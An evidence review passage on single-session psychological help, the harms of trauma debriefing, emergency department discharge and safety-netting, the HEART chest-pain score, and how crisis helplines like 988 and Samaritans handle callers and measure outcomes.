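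Schleider and Weisz found an average benefit of 0.46 at up to two weeks, 0.31 between two and 13 weeks, and 0.07 after that. The three figures come from different trials, so the apparent decline doesn't track one group of people. The late measurements may, for instance, come more often from trials of drinking and drug use, where single sessions did little at any point. A statistical test across all three periods was inconclusive, although the earliest and latest figures differed significantly.

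Evidence on adults is thinner. Kim and colleagues looked for trials of single-session, face-to-face talking therapy for common forms of depression and anxiety, and found six usable ones with 298 participants. Five showed some benefit for depression and one for anxiety, but four of the six had a high risk of bias. In a Colombian trial, psychology students with depressive symptoms had one session of behavioural activation. Two weeks later they were doing better than a waiting-list group by 0.74 standard deviations, but at four weeks the difference was no longer statistically significant.

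Some effects do last longer. In a trial of 2,452 American teenagers that Schleider's team published in 2022, those who had used Project ABC were still slightly less depressed three months later, by about 0.18 standard deviations, than those who had used a programme that encouraged them to share their feelings. Ball and colleagues cite effects that persisted at nine months, and evidence that effects last longer when people meet supportive cues afterwards. That is plausible for Project ABC, where a lot depends on whether the old teammate writes back.

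### Debriefing after trauma

Critical incident stress debriefing, a single-session treatment, spread around the world before anyone had tested it properly. Jeffrey Mitchell described it in 1983 as a structured discussion for emergency crews who had been through something terrible. A leader takes people through the facts of the event, what they thought at the time and how they felt, then tells them their reactions are normal and helps them plan ahead. It was meant to reduce distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive an event in flashbacks or nightmares, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge.

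During the 1980s and 1990s, organisations offered versions of this to burn patients, jurors in disturbing murder trials, train drivers who had seen people jump in front of their trains, and many others. Some British police forces made it compulsory, as did banks in Britain and Australia. Employers hoped it would prevent illness and perhaps lawsuits.

*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), an updated Cochrane review, covers 15 trials of a single debriefing session within a month of a traumatic event. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD. Symptoms were more severe in the debriefed group, by 0.11 standard deviations at one to four months (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.32) and by 0.26 at six to 13 months (0.01 to 0.50). Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

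The two trials with the longest follow-up produced the most worrying results. In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (1997), Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues randomly assigned 133 burn patients to a debriefing session or no debriefing. Assessors who didn't know which patients had been debriefed interviewed 110 of them at three and 13 months. By 13 months, 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) had PTSD, compared with four of the others (9%). The Cochrane reviewers put the odds ratio at 2.51, with a confidence interval from 1.24 to 5.09. By chance, though, the debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress from the start. Rose and colleagues report that adjusting for initial distress did not change the result, but also that initial distress predicted a bad outcome far better than debriefing did.

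The other trial took place at a hospital in Oxford, with 106 people who had been in road accidents. Half were offered about an hour with a researcher, mostly within two days of the crash. They went over the accident in detail, expressed their feelings, and heard about common reactions and the value of talking. They were also given a leaflet encouraging them to seek support from family and friends and to see their doctor if problems persisted. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (2000, reprinted 2003), traced 61 of the patients three years later.

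The two groups did not differ significantly in overall trauma symptoms. Patients who had been only mildly troubled at first did equally well with or without the session. Among those who started with many intrusive memories and a strong urge to avoid reminders, patients who had no session had recovered, while those who had one still had symptoms. That comparison included only 17 people. The debriefed group as a whole also reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with everyday life. They had worse limb injuries to begin with, but the differences in pain and daily functioning remained clear after the researchers adjusted for this.

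Neither trial would be convincing alone, and Mayou and his colleagues acknowledge that their one-hour individual session was shorter and less structured than the group session Mitchell designed. Rose and colleagues describe a trial that tested the group version on 1,050 peacekeeping soldiers and found neither benefit nor harm. The evidence that debriefing is useless is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harmful. But if the harm is real, a helper would never see it, because it appears months or years after a session that seemed to go well.

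*Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002), a meta-analysis of seven studies, found that people who received no help improved by 0.47 standard deviations. Those who had critical incident debriefing improved by only 0.13, and the uncertainty around that figure included no improvement. Counsellors could easily have believed that debriefing worked, since most people feel better as the weeks pass. A counsellor who rang clients a few months later would have heard from many who had recovered, and would have been falsely reassured without an undebriefed group for comparison.

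### Why it might do harm

One explanation is that an hour of debriefing may raise distress without leaving enough time for it to fall. Therapists who treat established PTSD have patients go over the event repeatedly. The patients' distress rises at first, then falls as they get used to the memory. For phobias, exposure to the feared thing can work in one session, but that session can last up to three hours, and the client approaches the spider or the needle in small steps, with time for the fear to subside.

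Debriefing might also interfere with recovery already under way. Some people cope by putting an event out of their minds for a while, and the Oxford patients were told to talk about it instead of suppressing it. Mayou and his co-authors suspect that this led some to brood. A list of symptoms to expect might also make people notice problems they would otherwise have missed, or even develop new ones. Rose and colleagues add that retelling may be especially bad for people who feel ashamed of what happened and don't say so.

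Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006) tested two of these explanations separately in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*. They studied 236 adults in Amsterdam who had been through an assault or accident about two weeks earlier. One group relived the event and its emotions in detail but learned nothing about symptoms, a second learned about symptoms without the emotional part, and a third had no session. All three improved at much the same rate. However, among people who were already jumpy, sleepless or otherwise on high alert, those who relived the event had more PTSD symptoms at six weeks than those who had no session. The educational session had no such effect.

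This makes the emotional retelling a more likely cause of any harm than the information, but the result comes from one subgroup, and the difference had disappeared by six months. It is less clear that timing was a cause. In both trials that suggested harm, people were debriefed soon after the event, but in another trial people debriefed within ten hours did better than those who waited more than 48.

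### What separates the two kinds of session

The umbrella review's −0.25 includes none of this because, as The Mental Elf notes, Schleider and her co-authors excluded reviews of critical incident debriefing. The exclusion is defensible, since debriefing aims to prevent a disorder in people who mostly don't have one. The figure therefore describes purpose-built programmes for particular problems, and can't be used to predict the effect of a well-meant conversation in general.

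*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* (O'Neill, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that current programmes differ from debriefing because people choose to take part, the content fits their symptoms and readiness, and they practise a skill. The Kooth user picks the subject, and the Project ABC user spends most of the time planning for next Saturday. In a debriefing, the protocol sets the subject, and the person spends most of the hour going back over the worst thing that has happened to them lately.

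The effect also depends on who receives the session. Most people who are distressed after a trauma recover unaided, so a session for everyone can help only a few of them and may disturb the rest. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, could not recommend longer programmes for everyone exposed to trauma either. Offering the Oxford session only to the most distressed people wouldn't have made it work, because they seemed to do worst. Those patients left with a leaflet and advice about when to see a doctor, but that didn't help enough, which suggests that sensible advice at the end of a session may not make up for harm done earlier in it.

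These contrasts come from separate sets of trials, with different people and different problems, so they can't prove which ingredient matters. But they do give an assistant reason to be careful with someone who was in a car crash yesterday. The user may start answering a well-meant "Tell me everything that happened" and close the window halfway through, when they are most distressed. If they want to talk about the crash, the assistant can follow their lead without pressing for detail.

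Instead of debriefing, Rose and colleagues favour "screen and treat", which means finding out who still has symptoms and offering them proven therapy. Mayou and his co-authors similarly suggest immediate practical help, then follow-up to identify people who aren't recovering. Both approaches need someone to check on the person weeks later. A helper who can't do that has to explain, before the conversation ends, how the person can check their own recovery.

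## How do emergency departments send people home safely?

*Speak Fast, Use Jargon, and Don't Repeat Yourself* (Atzema, Austin and colleagues, 2013) reports that 87% of emergency department patients go home. The doctors who treated them will probably never see most of them again.

Emergency doctors look for anything that could soon kill or disable a patient, treat what can't wait, and decide who can safely leave. They often do this without finding out what is wrong. *A prospective validation of the HEART score for chest pain patients* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2013) followed people who came to ten Dutch hospitals with chest pain. For 41% of them, the doctors' first diagnosis was no more specific than atypical or undifferentiated chest pain.

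Suppose a 52-year-old woman who smokes comes in with a sharp pain on the left side of her chest that began after she moved furniture. The doctor worries most about acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a sudden shortage of blood to the heart that may lead to one. About one in five people who come in with chest pain have it, according to *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*, while *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* puts the figure as low as one in ten. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. So is her level of troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Pressing on her ribs makes the pain worse. She has probably strained a muscle, but the doctor has no test that would prove it.

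### Preparing someone to leave

*Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists what US guidelines expect a discharge to cover: the diagnosis, how the illness will probably develop, care at home, medicines, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back. Patients should also get a chance to ask questions or show that they have understood.

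The diagnosis should include how sure the doctor is. The woman needs to hear that her tests make a heart attack unlikely and that a strained muscle is the best explanation. If the doctor only says "it's a muscle", she has no reason to pay attention when something changes. The doctor might also tell her which painkiller to take at home and how long to avoid heavy lifting.

Onward care means handing the patient over to someone who can continue the help, such as her family doctor. This works best when staff confirm an appointment before she leaves. Gorlick and colleagues report that patients who had to book for themselves often didn't seem to read the booking instructions.

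Safety-netting is planning for the chance that the doctor is wrong. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* sets out the three questions that Roger Neighbour, a British family doctor, used to describe it. He said doctors should ask themselves how the illness should develop if the diagnosis is correct, what would show that it is mistaken, and what they should do in that case. The patient needs to know the answers before she goes home, because she is the one who will see whether the illness develops as expected.

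If the doctor is right about the muscle, the pain should come mainly when she moves or presses on the spot, and should fade over a week or two. Pain that feels heavy or squeezing, spreads to her arm or jaw, or comes with sweating or breathlessness would suggest the doctor is wrong. In that case she should call an ambulance at once, without waiting for her appointment or driving herself in. If the pain simply hasn't improved after two weeks, she should see her family doctor.

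"Come back if you're worried" would leave out nearly all of this. She has just heard that her heart is probably fine, so she may blame a new pain on the same muscle. Most doctors do seem to know this. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, doctors responded to invented cases. For chest pain, 89% offered some safety-netting, and across all the cases, most of the advice named at least one specific symptom. But the doctors rarely said outright that the diagnosis might be wrong.

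Many guidelines recommend safety-netting, but there is little evidence about whether it makes patients safer. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* points out that a trial would have to withhold it from some patients, which may be unethical. The case for it therefore rests mostly on reasoning like that in the woman's example.

### How much gets through

Emergency department staff don't always tell patients what they need to know before sending them home. In *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025), researchers watched 175 patients at two US emergency departments from their first meeting with a clinician until they left. Staff told 87% of them the diagnosis but only 54% when to come back. The latter figure was 42% among patients who preferred a language other than English. Staff checked whether patients had understood in 53% of cases. Conversations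 about going home lasted less than three minutes in total, on average.

Even patients who hear everything often misunderstand some of it. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning et al., 2020) cites earlier studies in which 41% to 78% of patients left with gaps in their understanding. To identify serious gaps, *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department* (Sheikh, Brezar et al., 2018) counted understanding as poor only if the mistake could lead to harm. The researchers questioned 100 patients in Ottawa straight after the doctor had finished. Of the 80 who had heard when to return, 64% understood this poorly or not at all. The figure was 73% among the poorest patients and 41% among the richest, though these groups were small.

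*Patient Discharge Instructions in the Emergency Department and Their Effects on Comprehension* (Hoek, Anker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 51 studies. Correct recall averaged 47% among patients who had received only spoken instructions. Results ranged from 8% to 94%, partly because the studies tested recall of different things. The highest figure came from patients who had to remember one piece of advice, to see their family doctor, while the lowest was the share who could answer every question about a newly prescribed medicine.

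Medication instructions seem to be especially hard for older people to understand. *Do Patients Understand Their Discharge Instructions?* (Syrek and Kolacki, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 1,760 patients aged 60 and over, in which 85% understood their diagnosis but only 41% understood their medication instructions. Someone who asks an AI assistant how to come off an antidepressant needs medication instructions, which these patients understood less often than their diagnosis.

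Patients often don't realise that they have misunderstood. *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Alrazooqi, Alhashmi and AlNajjar, 2026) reports that only 8% of 100 patients in Dubai rated their own understanding of when to return as poor. The Dubai patients may really have understood better than those in Ottawa, and more than half of the people invited didn't take part. But Mahajan and colleagues also cite research in which most patients were unaware of what they had missed, so asking "Does that make sense?" is a weak check of whether a patient has understood.

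### Asking patients to explain it back

With teach-back, a nurse or doctor asks the patient to repeat the advice in their own words, then corrects whatever they missed. Mahajan and colleagues tested it at a hospital in Delft, in the Netherlands. The first 239 patients were discharged as usual. A researcher listened to what the doctor told them, then asked them about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and reasons to return, skipping any topic the doctor hadn't mentioned. The hospital then trained its nurses for a week. For the next 244 patients, a nurse did teach-back after the doctor left, and then the researcher asked the same questions.

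Straight after discharge, 49% of usual-care patients had a gap in at least one topic, compared with 11.9% of the teach-back group. Rehearsal probably explains part of this difference, since the nurse had gone through the same four topics with the teach-back group minutes earlier. In phone calls two to four days later, which were a harder test, 53.1% of usual-care patients had a gap, compared with 34.1% of the teach-back group. Teach-back still helped, but 30.1% of the patients who had done it did not fully know when to come back, compared with 51.4% of usual-care patients.

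Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of a discharge talk of just over three minutes. The study was not randomised, and more of the usual-care patients left during the busiest hours (68% versus 44%), although adjusting for this made little difference. Teach-back also couldn't make up for what the doctors left out. They told only 63% of the patients when to return, and the figures for that topic exclude the rest.

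Hoek and colleagues describe better evidence from a randomised trial of people who had trouble with health information. Teach-back improved their understanding of follow-up instructions but did not significantly improve their understanding of the diagnosis or treatment.

Some patients dislike teach-back. Gorlick and colleagues reviewed seven studies of it and reported better recall but lower satisfaction. In one study, patients found it condescending. The wording may matter, because "Tell me what I just said" sounds like a test, whereas "I want to check that I explained this properly" puts the responsibility for any mistake on the nurse. The Delft nurses used open questions so that patients wouldn't feel interrogated.

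### Leaflets and videos

In the review by Hoek and colleagues, average recall was 47% with spoken instructions alone, 58% when patients also had written ones, and 67% with video. These averages come from different studies, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Written stories from other parents did not improve recall, and neither did follow-up phone calls in the two studies that tried them.

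Atzema and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Toronto with patients who had one of 38 diagnoses, such as a sprained ankle or a kidney stone. Everyone received the usual discharge, and one group was also given the address of a three-to-six-minute online video. When a researcher phoned three to seven days later with three questions, the video group averaged 2.5 correct answers and the other group 2.1. But the analysis included only 58 people from the video group and 75 from the other, because more of the video group refused to answer. Some of those who refused said they hadn't watched the video. If the people who dropped out were the least interested in their instructions, the trial overstated the benefit.

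Standardised written instructions have a mixed record. Of seven studies found by Gorlick and colleagues, four reported better understanding, two reported no change, and one described its instructions without testing them. In a pilot study, *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024) compared 20 patients who received a hospital's new, simpler instructions with 25 seen before the change. Patients with the simpler instructions better understood how long the illness would last and when to return. They could look at their papers while answering, so the study tested whether they could find the advice, which is arguably what matters at home.

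An AI assistant has an advantage here because its advice is usually in writing, so the user can reread it. But if the symptom that means they should call a doctor is in the sixth paragraph of a long reply, they may miss it and be no better off than a patient who didn't read the leaflet.

### Does better understanding improve health?

Nobody has shown convincingly how emergency departments can send people home safely. Hoek and colleagues examined only what patients remembered, and called for research on whether remembering helps them recover. Gorlick and colleagues found that few studies had measured return visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Three studies of nurses who coordinated discharges counted return visits, and two of them found fewer. But neither of the two that checked whether patients took their new medicines found an improvement.

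The evidence on leaflets is no more encouraging for people leaving hospital wards. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* pooled trials of ways to improve communication, and the programmes that included written handouts did no better on readmissions or on whether patients followed their treatment.

Atzema and colleagues argue that patients benefit from understanding their instructions because those who understand them are more likely to follow them, and those who follow them tend to do better. Both claims rest on associations. In Ottawa, richer patients understood more, but they may also have found it easier to pay for medicines and take days off work, so money could explain some of the better health that goes with understanding.

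Return visits are also an awkward measure of success. If the woman with chest pain develops a squeezing pain on Thursday, remembers the warning and comes back in time, safety-netting has worked, but the hospital still counts a return visit. A better measure would be how many people with a missed heart attack got treatment in time. Such cases are rare, so researchers would have to follow a great many patients to count them.

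### What one doctor can't learn alone

Doctors need to know how often patients like this woman turn out to have a serious heart problem. *Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* defines calibration as the relationship between clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and how often they are right. If a doctor is 98% sure that each of 100 patients can safely go home, we would expect about two of them to have a serious problem afterward, so the doctor is overconfident if ten do.

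An emergency doctor can hardly ever make that comparison. A patient who recovers has no reason to call, and one who gets worse may go to another hospital. Even a doctor who heard about every case would see too few patients to judge the risk. Suppose a doctor sends home 100 people who each have a 2% chance of a serious heart problem. There is a 13% chance that none of them will have one, in which case the doctor could easily conclude that the risk was close to zero.

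Researchers can follow thousands of patients from many hospitals and turn the results into a rule. A doctor can then use the rule for a patient they will never hear from again.

### The HEART score

The HEART score is one such rule for chest pain. Its Dutch inventors based it on clinical experience and the medical literature rather than a statistical analysis of past patients. They made it simple enough to add up without a calculator, with five items that each score 0, 1 or 2.

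| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | The woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History (the patient's account of the pain) | Slightly or not suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious | 0 |
| ECG | Normal | Minor, nonspecific changes | Marked changes that suggest too little blood is reaching the heart | 0 |
| Age | 45 or under | Between 45 and 65 | 65 or over | 1 |
| Risk factors, such as smoking or diabetes | None known | One or two | Three or more, or known artery disease | 1 |
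| Troponin | Normal | One to three times the limit | At least three times the limit | 0 |

Her total is 2, and scores from 0 to 3 count as low. To measure the risk for people with low scores, Backus and colleagues enrolled 2,440 people with chest pain in 2008 and 2009. They calculated each score from information collected within about an hour of arrival. Then they searched hospital records for anyone who, within six weeks, had a heart attack, needed a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery, had a narrowing that could have been treated this way, or died of any cause. When the records lacked this information, they phoned the patient or the family doctor.

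Of the 870 people with low scores, 15 (1.7%) had one of these events, compared with 16.6% of those with scores of 4 to 6 and 50.1% of those with scores of 7 to 10. A randomly chosen patient who had an event would have a higher score than one who didn't about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The only death in the low-scoring group was a suicide seven days after the visit. No heart score could have predicted it, and the researchers learned of it only because they tracked deaths from all causes for every patient.

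With 15 events among 870 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.7% rate runs from about 1.0% to 2.8%. The researchers also lost track of 45 patients, whom they describe as relatively young and unlikely to be ill. If all 45 had scored low and five had had an event, the rate would have been 2.2%. However, doctors treated everyone as usual and probably caught some of the 15 events before the patient went home, so fewer than 1.7% may have left with an unnoticed problem.

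Whether 1.7% is low enough is partly a value judgement. Backus and colleagues counted a group as low-risk if fewer than 5% had an event. No guideline sets an acceptable rate of missed cases, according to *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, but most emergency doctors surveyed want it below 1%. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* describes 2% as the generally accepted margin. A hospital that admitted all 870 low scorers would have kept in 58 people for each one who had an event, adding cost and unnecessary treatment.

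For the woman with a score of 2, the rule supports going home, with safety-netting in case she is one of the roughly two in a hundred. The doctor can tell her that risk honestly because somebody followed up the earlier patients.

Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, tested what happened when doctors acted on the score. Nine Dutch hospitals switched from usual care to score-guided care at different times, in random order. Of the low scorers, 2.0% had a major event within six weeks, according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*. This is close to the earlier 1.7%, so the score seems to remain reliable when doctors act on it.

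The HEART score still depends on judgement, particularly about the patient's history. If a second doctor found the woman's account highly suspicious, her score would rise from 2 to 4 and she would probably stay for observation. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* suggests that this subjectivity may help explain why some studies have found event rates of up to 3.3% among people who score exactly 3.

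An assistant chatting with her at home could ask about the pain, her age and her risk factors, but it couldn't take an ECG or measure troponin. Without those results it can't calculate her score, so it shouldn't use the 1.7% figure to reassure her.

### Telling doctors what happened

A rule corrects the profession's estimates, but individual doctors may still apply it badly. Chern, How and colleagues (2005), in *Decreasing clinically significant adverse events using feedback to emergency physicians*, studied a department with 82,000 visits a year. From August to mid-November 2001, staff phoned patients after they went home and told the doctors what had happened to those patients. Clinically significant adverse events were less common than in the previous three and a half months. This before-and-after comparison is encouraging, but a change in season, staffing or the kind of patient could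 also explain the drop.

Other research on feedback to emergency doctors is limited. *Improving emergency physician performance using audit and feedback* describes most of the studies as small. More recently, developers built a system that shows emergency clinicians how their patients fared, but *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* evaluates its design and usability, not whether it benefits patients.

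More evidence supports feedback about what clinicians do. *Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* cites a 2012 Cochrane review in which summaries of clinicians' performance led to small to moderate improvements in care, mainly by getting them to follow recommended practice more often. A department can give this feedback without tracing patients, for instance by telling each doctor how often they explain to patients when to come back.

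News about outcomes can also mislead. A doctor who hears about one missed heart attack may start admitting everyone with chest pain, even if it was the only miss in 100 discharges, a rate well within what the profession accepts. To judge that miss properly, the doctor also needs to know that the other 99 patients were fine, which means following up with every patient, or a random sample, instead of waiting to hear from the ones who come back.

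## What do anonymous helplines achieve, and how can they know?

Emergency departments can phone their patients afterwards because they have names and numbers on file. Many helplines have neither, so if a caller doesn't ring again, the helpline usually can't find out whether they are still alive.

Helplines and AI assistants now attract some of the same people. In a survey of where US adults under 50 look for mental health support, far more named generative AI than the national crisis line, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*.

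### How a call runs

That crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, named after the three-digit number that replaced its ten-digit one in July 2022. It routes calls, texts and chats to more than 200 independent local centres, where paid staff or volunteers answer them. Contacts grew from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*.

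Suppose a man calls at two in the morning, a week after his partner left. The counsellor lets him talk and tries to understand what has happened. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, so she also asks whether he has thought about it in the past few days. If he says yes, she works through a safety assessment. If he has already harmed himself that day, she must find out whether he is in immediate danger. Otherwise, they will probably agree on how he can get through the night and what he will do if the thoughts come back. She may also refer him to a mental health service.

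He can do all this without giving his name. Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer calls in the UK and Ireland, tells callers they needn't say who they are, and its volunteers don't see their numbers. The charity wants people to feel safe enough to say how they really feel. It also says a stranger can be easier to talk to, because callers don't have to worry about the stranger's feelings or opinion of them. Some people may turn to chatbots for similar reasons.

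Asking for personal details can put people off. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian suicide prevention website where many users left when they reached a question about personal information.

The anonymity isn't complete, though. According to Samaritans' *Privacy Statement*, central office staff can see some identifying information that volunteers can't, much as an AI provider may hold account details that its model never receives.

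### When a caller is in danger

Samaritans and 988 differ most over callers who may be about to end their lives and don't want anyone to intervene. Samaritans has policies on confidentiality and self-determination, the principle that callers make their own decisions. It will call an ambulance for an adult who can't decide about their own safety, for example because they don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. It also makes exceptions to confidentiality for court orders, bomb warnings and threats to other people.

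Samaritans' grounds for calling an ambulance concern the caller's ability to decide, so the charity appears to let an adult who understands the danger refuse one. Even when those grounds exist, it can send help only if it has information that identifies the caller.

A 988 counsellor has less discretion. She must first try to involve the man in keeping himself safe, using the least invasive option that will work. But if he is at imminent risk and can't or won't help keep himself safe, or if he has already begun an attempt, she must ask emergency services to go to him, with or without his consent. The centre must then check whether they reached him. A supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

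Counsellors don't often send emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) covers nearly two million calls to centres that supplied data between late 2019 and 2023. Emergency services went out in 2.0% of the calls, and in 0.8% the caller definitely hadn't agreed. In about one in seven of these dispatches, responders couldn't find the person. The decision may also depend on who answers the call. At four centres in 2007, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, although some centres may have had more callers in acute danger.

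In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of US adults worried that 988 would send the police, and 40% worried that they would have to go to hospital. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to interventions without consent.

A counsellor who sends an ambulance against a caller's wishes may save someone who would later be grateful, but the possibility of an unwanted ambulance may stop other people from calling or from answering honestly. To find out whether sending unwanted ambulances saves more lives than not sending them, researchers would need to know what happened to callers and to people who decided not to call. Anonymous services mostly lack this information, and their call records can't show how many people never called.

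### Listening in

The American rescue policy grew partly out of what researchers heard on crisis calls. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara's team silently monitored calls to a US crisis line network that preceded the Lifeline, rating both the caller's state and the helper's behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, summarises what the monitors heard in 1,431 crisis calls.

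Helpers didn't ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6% of calls, helpers fell below minimum standards, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. The researchers started an emergency rescue themselves in two cases where the helper had not. Drapeau adds that the monitors heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and that emergency services went out for only six. The network's successor then wrote guidelines for helping callers at imminent risk.

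On average, callers were in a somewhat better state by the end of the call, although many of the individual measures didn't change significantly. Callers did better, and hung up less often, when the helper showed empathy and respect and worked on the problem with them. It seems plausible that this approach helped, but it is also easier to be warm and collaborative with a caller who is already calming down, so the callers' improvement may explain some of the helpers' behavior.

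A randomised trial deals with this problem better. Madelyn Gould's team introduced a suicide intervention course across Lifeline centres in stages and compared trained counsellors with those still waiting for the course. Monitors rated 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high with a trained counsellor (confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). If half of callers improved with an untrained counsellor, about 64% would improve with a trained one.

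Callers who spoke to trained counsellors also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. These counsellors explored reasons for living more often, but were no more likely to ask about suicide plans or past attempts. This is good evidence that a helper's skill affects how a caller feels by the end of a call. Because everyone in the trial reached a counsellor, it couldn't measure how much better a call is than no call.

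Practice has probably improved since Mishara's team listened in. When other researchers monitored ten Californian hotlines in 2014, counsellors at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at hotlines outside the network.

Text conversations can be harder to judge, since nobody can hear the person's voice. In a study of 526 Dutch crisis chats, 64% had no data on whether the person's ambivalence about suicide had changed. Most of the rest showed no change, and almost as many people got worse as got better. Users' own reports are more favourable. Among suicidal people who completed surveys before and after a Lifeline chat, 45% said they were less suicidal at the end. Spahn and colleagues conclude that counsellors can achieve similar results by text and by phone, but most of the evidence concerns short-term effects.

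### Two weeks later

To learn how callers fare in the weeks after a call, researchers have to persuade them to give up some anonymity and talk again. Gould's group did this in a study published in 2007 and found that callers' hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die all fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the next few weeks, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of the callers had suicidal thoughts again. The best predictor of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour was how strongly a caller still intended to die when the call ended.

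Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers to 12 centres, on average 13 days after their calls. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped at least a little, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. However, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call, which is close to the 2007 figure. These answers are compatible, because a call can get someone through a night without changing what made them suicidal.

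The 437 people interviewed were a selected group. At the end of calls, counsellors asked 1,169 suicidal callers whether researchers could contact them, and 900 agreed. The researchers chose 642 of these, but 22 proved ineligible, 141 couldn't be reached and 42 declined. Just under half of the callers asked took part, not counting the 258 who agreed but weren't chosen. Counsellors didn't ask callers who needed emergency services, and they couldn't ask anyone who had already hung up. The group also excludes anyone who died before the interview.

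The 88.1% figure needs particular care because it relies on people guessing what they would have done without the call. Of the people interviewed, 111 said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. The totals for each answer imply that at least 57 of them also said the call stopped them from killing themselves. Some may have come to see the danger differently afterwards, and others may have answered out of gratitude.

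The study also had no control group. People tend to call when they feel worst, so many would feel better two weeks later even if nobody had answered, just as most people in the debriefing trials recovered without a session. Finding out how many would require leaving some calls unanswered, which a helpline can't do.

The interviews offer some clues about which parts of a call matter. Callers who rated their counsellor highly for listening, solving problems with them and discussing their safety were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. About two-thirds had made a plan for what to do if they became suicidal again. Of these, 73.4% said the call had stopped them "a lot", compared with 57.1% of those without a plan. A plan made no clear difference to whether the thoughts came back, but, like a doctor's safety-netting, it is meant for when they do.

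Referrals to mental health services had no clear relationship with any of the outcomes. One reason may be that many people don't use them. Hoffberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of 654 referred callers, in which 41.9% followed through. Callers who weren't already in treatment were much less likely to use a mental health referral than those who were (26.1% compared with 76.7%).

### A year later

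A hotline in Beijing tries to keep in touch with every caller at high risk. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,000 young people who called in 2017 or 2018. Each was planning to attempt suicide within 72 hours, had attempted it in the previous two weeks, or was in the middle of an attempt. Staff called them back after a day, a week, and one, three, six and 12 months.

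The staff reached 1,656 of them at least once. Of these, 271 attempted suicide during the follow-up period and seven died by suicide, 16.8% in all. Six of the seven deaths and 60% of the first attempts came within a month of the original call.

Callers had rated their distress and suicidal intent from 0 to 100 at the beginning and end of that call. After adjusting for other risk factors, the researchers found that callers whose intent fell later attempted or died by suicide at a 44% lower rate than those whose intent didn't. The rate was 39% lower for callers whose distress fell than for those whose distress didn't. Changes during a single call can therefore help predict which callers are in most danger over the following months.

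Wu and colleagues go further and suggest that the help itself had a lasting effect. The study can't establish that, because the callers who improved may have had less serious problems or more support at home. The staff also gave further help to anyone they found at high risk during a follow-up call, so the results don't show the effect of one conversation alone.

The 16.8% has another problem. The researchers accumulated 8,045 months of observation, or less than five months per person. They stopped counting after someone's first suicidal act, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall from 12 months. Many people must have dropped out, and some of them may have attempted suicide later without the researchers knowing.

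### Who goes missing

The Beijing staff never reached the other 344 callers, who had more often reported high suicidal intent when they first called. Leaving them out probably makes the group look safer than it was. In one American study, though, researchers reached about half of 1,617 callers, and these had been more overwhelmed than the ones they missed. Researchers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that missing callers are always worse off or always better off. In a Quebec study, the one-week results covered only 8.7% of the original sample, so researchers can infer very little from them about the rest.

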